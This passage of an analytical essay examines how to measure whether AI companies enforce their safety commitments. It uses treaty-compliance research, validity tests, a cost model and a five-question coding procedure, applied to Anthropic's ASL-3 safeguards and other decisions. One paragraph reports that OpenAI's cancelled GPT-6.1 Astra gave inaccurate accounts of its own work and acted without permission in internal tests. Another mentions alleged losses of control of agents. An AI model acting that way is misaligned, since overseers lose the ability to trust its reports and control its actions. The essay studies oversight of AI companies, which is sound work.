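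Karnofsky's claim about pressure is fairly credible, since it embarrasses his employer and fits the obvious incentives. But it also supports his own case, because he had been pushing for about a year to remove the commitments that he says caused the pressure. Zvi adds in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky wasn't at Anthropic when it made those commitments, so he is a better witness to how they worked than to what the company originally meant by them.

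In the replies to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, one critic wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding on the company. Karnofsky answered that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what to whom. Dated messages could settle what was promised, but recollections on either side probably can't.

Karnofsky's view that nobody made an unreasonable call needs more support than the claim about pressure does. He was advising on the decisions he is now judging, and another reader complained that he has a financial conflict of interest because he is married to one of Anthropic's co-founders. None of this shows that he is wrong. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 without proof that the risk was high, which suggests that it could reach an inconvenient conclusion. But those safeguards were achievable,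 whereas crossing the next thresholds might have stopped the company's work for years, so the ASL-3 decision is weak evidence of how it would handle those thresholds.

Outsiders could test his judgment if Anthropic gave several independent specialists the evidence behind each past decision, without the company's conclusion. His view would be much more convincing if they usually placed the models below the same thresholds. If they often placed them above, the pressure may have affected the results even though everyone believed they were being reasonable. The specialists would need the raw test results as well as the final reports, because the pressure could also have affected which tests staff ran and when they stopped.

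## Combining the measures and testing their validity

Researchers can judge a company's enforcement using coded texts, disclosure scores, expert ratings, event records, government records, audits and insiders' accounts. Before combining these, they need to check that each one measures enforcement and not something related, such as openness. *Validity* is the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to measure. Two coders could agree perfectly on how many pages of safety policy each company has published, but the page count would still be useless as a measure of enforcement.

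### Three tests of a measure

Political scientists commonly check whether a measure covers the concept they have defined, whether it agrees with other measures of that concept, and whether it behaves the way well-supported theories predict. They try to keep these checks separate from arguments about the definition. For example, someone who says that a count of fines misses settlements is criticizing the measure. Better data won't settle an objection that the enforcement of a bad policy isn't worth studying, because that objection is to the concept.

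Some well-known measures of democracy failed the coverage test because they counted only whether men could vote, even though the definition they were based on included votes for everyone. A score for a framework's contents covers neither checks for breaches nor consequences, so it can't measure enforcement, however careful the coding is. A count of fines covers consequences but leaves out inspections that found nothing. The AI Safety Index's overall grade covers too much, because it also includes current harms and whether the company returned a survey.

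*How (Not) to measure institutions* (Voigt, 2013) recommends measuring specific rules instead of broad ideas like "the rule of law", and measuring each one both on paper and in practice. It also discusses the criticism that popular measures of property rights give the same score to a dictator who chooses to respect property and an elected leader who has to. AI researchers could easily make the same mistake, because a company's record of conduct looks the same whether it tests its models because its engineers want the results or only because its policy requires it.

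The agreement test is easy to run on existing scores. Six Western companies appear in both the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index and the 2026 AI Safety Index. The two rankings nearly match, except that OpenAI and Google swap second and third place, and xAI and Mistral swap the last two. If *d* is the difference between a company's two ranks and *n* is the number of companies, the rank correlation is

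ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / [n × (n² − 1)] = 1 − 24/210 = 0.89

Two random rankings of six companies would match this well only about one time in 60. But the agreement doesn't show that either index measures enforcement. Publishing more raises a company's score on both, on one by design and on the other because its reviewers rely mostly on company documents. Researchers therefore also need to show that a measure of enforcement agrees less with measures of other things than with other evidence of enforcement. If a proposed enforcement score followed the transparency ranking more closely than it followed breaches found by auditors, it would probably be measuring transparency.

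The theory test checks whether a measure reproduces a relationship researchers already trust. For instance, a graded measure of democracy supported the idea that democracies don't fight one another, while a yes-or-no measure didn't, which counted in favor of the graded one. For AI policies, a safe prediction is that companies keep easy promises more often than demanding ones. Suppose a measure showed a company keeping 95 percent of its promises to update web pages and the same share of its promises to delay dangerous models. The company might be exceptionally principled, but more likely it avoids declaring that the demanding promises apply, or the coders accepted its word. Researchers who use this prediction to check a measure can't then use the same measure to prove the prediction.

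### When compliance costs nothing

A valid measure of compliance may still show little about whether a rule matters. In the early 1990s, several scholars of international law reported that states generally keep their treaties although hardly anyone punishes violations. They concluded that technical help, transparency and dispute resolution work better than penalties. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that states choose which treaties to sign, and mostly choose ones that require little of them.

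They illustrate this with a school board member who wants to know if budget cuts have harmed her district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, and counts about the same number of mistakes in both. Her orchestras rehearse 75 percent less, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her orchestras may have switched to easier music.

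Downs and colleagues define a treaty's *depth* as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. (Brinks and colleagues call this ambition.) A 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol. When trade rules became deeper in the 1990s, governments made retaliation against violators almost automatic. Among the exceptions are large arms cuts at the end of the Cold War, which had no provision for enforcement, but Downs and colleagues suspect that the collapse of the Soviet system explains those.

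A model of a tariff treaty shows why rules that require larger changes in behavior need stronger enforcement. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent, and each can punish cheating by temporarily or permanently abandoning the treaty. The threat of abandoning it for two periods is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut. Even the threat of abandoning it forever can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits as the cut gets larger.

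A similar calculation applies to one company and one commitment. Let *b* be what the company gains from the required action itself, *c* what the action costs, and *p* what the company expects to lose by breaking the rule, including fines, lawsuits and damage to its reputation. Without the rule it acts if b ≥ c, and with the rule it acts if b + p ≥ c. So the rule changes its conduct only when

b < c ≤ b + p

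Suppose that delaying a model would cost a company $60 million and save it $20 million in expected accidents, and that breaking its promise to delay would cost it $50 million. The company delays because of the promise, since not delaying would cost it $70 million in accidents and penalties for breaking the promise. If the delay cost only $15 million, it would delay even without the promise, and if the delay cost $100 million, it would break the promise. A company that promises only actions that cost less than they save will therefore have a perfect record even without enforcement. AI companies can do this more easily than governments can, because a company can write its safety framework alone, while a state has to negotiate a treaty with other states.

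### Can a rule select and constrain at once?

The replies to this argument mostly concern an article in the International Monetary Fund's treaty that bars members from restricting payments for trade and other current transactions. In 2000, the political scientist Beth Simmons estimated that accepting the article made countries up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, asked whether the countries that accepted it were simply the ones already inclined to comply. After adjusting for this, she estimated the effect at 13 percentage points.

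Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, answered that a treaty can do both. Governments that expect to comply are more likely to sign, and once they have signed, they try harder to comply when conditions get worse because their reputations are at stake. Simmons and Hopkins also traced most of the fall from 27 to 13 to other choices in the statistical model, particularly how it handled time. With those choices held constant, correcting for selection lowered the estimated effect from 16.4 to 12.9 points for countries one year past their last restriction. Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, reanalyzed the data with fewer assumptions and found both effects, though the constraint was smaller and lasted much longer than Simmons had first estimated.

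Simmons and Hopkins add that compliance before a rule applies can be an effect of the rule, because a government may prepare so that it can keep its word later. This effect was small in their matched sample, where countries restricted payments 70.5 percent of the time four years before signing and 65.9 percent by the time they signed. But AI companies may build safeguards months before a model reaches the relevant threshold, and comparing conduct just before and just after the threshold would miss that preparation.

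Downs and colleagues are right that a high compliance rate proves little, but the replies show that selection doesn't make a rule useless. The companies with the strictest frameworks were probably the most cautious to begin with, but their frameworks may still restrain them when competition increases. There are too few AI companies to separate the effect of selection from the effect of the framework statistically, as earlier research did with more than a hundred countries. Researchers have to look instead for particular decisions in which a company delayed, restricted or spent something because of its framework.

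### Four costly decisions

The table lists four candidates from 2025 and 2026. The difficult part is showing that a decision was made because of the rule, so the last column gives a judgment of how much of each decision the written policy explains.

| Decision | Cost | Link to the written policy | Explained by the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic applies ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Security work, extra computing, some harmless requests blocked | The policy required them unless Anthropic could rule out the need | Largely |
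| OpenAI pauses one kind of training for two weeks (summer 2026) | Lost training time | A clause on Critical capability may have applied | Partly at most |
| OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | A nearly finished product | No clause identified | Unknown |
| Anthropic delays its next model (November 2026) | At least six weeks | No clause identified | Probably little |

The ASL-3 case is the strongest. Anthropic describes more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights, and filters that check what goes into and comes out of the model. The filters added "moderate" computing costs and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. Anthropic says it had not yet determined that Claude Opus 4 needed these protections and applied them as a precaution. By its own summary, however, the policy required the higher standard for any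 model that the company had not shown to be sufficiently far below the threshold, so the protections were arguably already mandatory. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) adds that Anthropic began preparing before any model required the safeguards, the kind of early compliance that Simmons and Hopkins describe. Karnofsky's recollection that researchers prioritized the filters largely because of the policy supports the same reading.

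There are two reasons for caution. Anthropic narrowed the security standard that same month, which made it easier to meet. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* also argues that the release abandoned an earlier promise about ASL-4, the next safety level. Anthropic had already removed that promise from its policy, so the release didn't violate the version in force. But a company that keeps one commitment while deleting another should get credit only for the one it kept.

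OpenAI gave up more when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the company had planned to launch the model in ChatGPT and its coding tool in October, and it was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks alone. In internal tests, it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead without asking permission. This is good evidence that OpenAI's testing can stop a release, but not that its safety framework stopped this one. OpenAI might have cancelled the model anyway to avoid selling an unreliable product, particularly after the summer's hacking incident, so *b* may already have been greater than *c* in the notation above.

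The same doubt applies to Anthropic's delay. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" and that no specific incident had prompted the delay. Since April, the company's policy has stated explicitly that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it. Unless some clause required this delay, it counts as overperformance. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, eleven days after they began trading. The jump suggests that investors weren't expecting a large loss, though one day's share price isn't enough to show that the delay cost the company nothing.

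News reports also differ on what Anthropic delayed. Ortutay describes a delay in training, while Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a delay in release. The difference affects how much Anthropic gives up, since a company can keep training and using a model it hasn't released. Johnson also reports that Amodei may extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January. An extension would be more informative than the original announcement, especially if a competitor had released a better model by then.

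### How ratings change what they measure

Companies read their ratings and respond to them. That is partly the purpose of publishing ratings, but it can also make a measure less valid over time.

The World Bank's Doing Business index, which compared countries' business regulations, is the best-known example. The political scientists Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons have studied how such indicators put pressure on governments through domestic voters, investors, and officials' concern for their reputations. They found that countries were more likely to criminalize human trafficking once the U.S. State Department began grading them. With Rush Doshi, they found that governments also changed their business regulations in response to the Doing Business rankings.

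Some of these changes had less effect than the rankings implied. India rose from 142nd place to 63rd between the 2015 and 2020 editions, but the Bank collected its Indian data only in Delhi and Mumbai, so the government could improve India's rank without helping firms elsewhere. The Bank ended the index in 2021 after outside investigators concluded that staff had altered figures for China and other countries, in China's case under pressure from senior officials. The 2018 edition ranked China 78th when it should have been 85th.

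AI ratings can have similar effects. Some companies disclosed their protections for model weights because the Foundation Model Transparency Index included an indicator for this, which was useful. But a company could write a whistleblowing policy to earn a point and then ignore the policy. If many companies do this, the indicator will no longer separate careful companies from careless ones.

One safeguard is to change some checks every year without announcing which. Changing all of them would make it impossible to compare years, so researchers could publish a pool of 100 possible checks, use the same 20 every year, and draw another 20 at random from the rest. If they choose the fixed 20 at random too, the two sets should be equally difficult on average. A company that passes 18 of the fixed checks and 12 of the surprise ones has probably prepared for the fixed ones. With so few checks, though,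 the 95 percent confidence interval for that difference of 30 percentage points runs from about 5 to 55 points.

An auditor could also make unannounced checks by choosing one recent release at random and asking for the dated test logs within two days, which leaves little time to create them after the request. The company would have to agree to this in advance, and the auditor should accept a short delay for security reasons. Raters also shouldn't sell advice to the companies they rate. Nobody has yet shown that these safeguards work on AI companies. The closest evidence is the experiment in Gujarat, where a package of changes that included random rechecks made pollution auditors more honest.

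### A procedure for one commitment

Once researchers have set aside untestable clauses, they can reach a verdict on each remaining commitment by answering five questions in order.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Was the commitment in force on that date? | Go to 2 | Untriggered |
| 2. Had its conditions been met? | Go to 3 | Untriggered |
| 3. Can outsiders tell what the company did? | If it kept the commitment, go to 4. If it broke it, go to 5 | Unobservable |
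| 4. Did keeping it require a delay, restriction or expense that the company would otherwise have avoided? | Enforced | Kept but not tested by cost |
| 5. Did the breach bring a consequence? | Enforced | Broken without consequence |

A "no" to the second question requires evidence. Without it, the verdict is "unobservable".

A verdict of "enforced" should state whether the company kept an expensive promise or broke it and faced a consequence, as the French parties did when they accepted fines instead of fielding more women. Rewriting the rule to permit the conduct doesn't count as a consequence. If the company kept an expensive promise, that suggests internal or external pressure was strong enough to make it do so. If the facts or the meaning of a clause are disputed, coders should run the procedure once for each side's version and publish both verdicts. OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex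 would be coded "untriggered" on the company's reading and, unless California acts, "broken without consequence" on its critics' reading.

### Two worked examples

The company commitment is Anthropic's old three-month deadline for evaluations, which it missed by three days. The commitment was in force and triggered, and outsiders know about the breach because Anthropic reported it in an October 2024 review of its own compliance. The only reported response was a new policy with a longer interval, so the verdict is "broken without consequence".

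That verdict sounds harsh for a three-day delay, so each verdict needs a severity score beside it. More importantly, Anthropic said in the same review that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A late test with these techniques would have been safer than an on-time test without them, though Anthropic considered the risk that it had badly underestimated its models to be low.

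New York City's Local Law 144, a public rule, requires employers that rely on certain hiring software to publish a bias audit. Students checked 267 employers and found audits from 14. The law was in force, but outsiders can't tell whether it required audits from the other 253, so the verdict for those is "unobservable". The 14 kept the commitment, assuming the law covered them. They had to pay an auditor, but the greater burden would have been publishing an embarrassing result, and very few of the published results were embarrassing. Most of the 14 therefore fit "kept but not tested by cost". State auditors later found 17 potential violations. If all 17 were real, the city had missed at least 16, which count as "broken without consequence".

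The example also shows that the procedure can miss a rule's effect on behavior. The employer that avoided automated tools for its New York jobs in order to comply is coded "untriggered", the same verdict as an employer that had never considered using them. An AI company could likewise stop short of a capability threshold because of the requirements its policy sets beyond that point. Coders should record evidence of such avoidance separately, since none of the five verdicts can show it.

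### When the evidence disagrees

OpenAI came first in the study of the White House commitments, a close second for the content of its framework, and third of six on transparency. Expert reviewers gave it a C, and California alleges that the company disclosed only about a third of the times it lost control of its agents. These results concern different things, so they don't contradict one another, and their average would have no clear meaning.

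A real conflict arises when two sources disagree about the same commitment. *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science* (Crasnow, 2025) examines a similar conflict between expert ratings and factual indicators of democracy. Crasnow compares improving such measures to the history of the thermometer. Scientists used their unreliable sensations of heat to develop instruments, then used the instruments to correct those sensations.

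Researchers studying AI policies could treat disagreements in the same way, as a reason to recheck both measures. If experts rate a company's testing poorly but its event record shows no breaches, the experts may be reacting to the company's reputation, or the record may be missing breaches that never became public. An auditor could find out which by checking the logs for a few releases. Until someone does, dated evidence about the particular commitment should count for more than a general rating, and documents for more than recollections.

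### Reporting results for a dozen companies

Suppose a company has 40 testable commitments. It kept 4 at some sacrifice and 11 without any, and broke 2 that were easy to keep, without consequence. Another 13 were never triggered, and outsiders could not observe the remaining 10. Researchers should publish these five counts before any percentage. The company kept 15 of the 17 commitments that outsiders could check, or 88 percent. If all 10 unobservable commitments had been triggered, the true figure could be anywhere from 56 percent (15/27) to 93 percent (25/27).

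The four expensive commitments are the most informative, but there are only four of them. Under the earlier formula for inspections that find no breaches, a company that breaks half of its expensive commitments would still keep all four about 6 percent of the time (0.5⁴). If a company breaks 10 percent of them, its chance of a perfect record falls below 5 percent only after 29 cases, and no AI company is likely to have that many soon. These figures also assume that the cases are independent, but one change of chief executive could affect them all.

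Comparisons between companies also depend heavily on which companies are included. In the earlier comparison of two indices, leaving out Anthropic alone lowers the correlation from 0.89 to 0.80, and the odds of a match that good by chance rise from one in 60 to one in 15. Researchers should recalculate any such result with each company left out in turn. They should also say what evidence would change each important verdict. For example, the verdict on the ASL-3 safeguards would change from "enforced" to "kept but not tested by cost" if internal messages showed that Anthropic had already decided to build them for commercial reasons.
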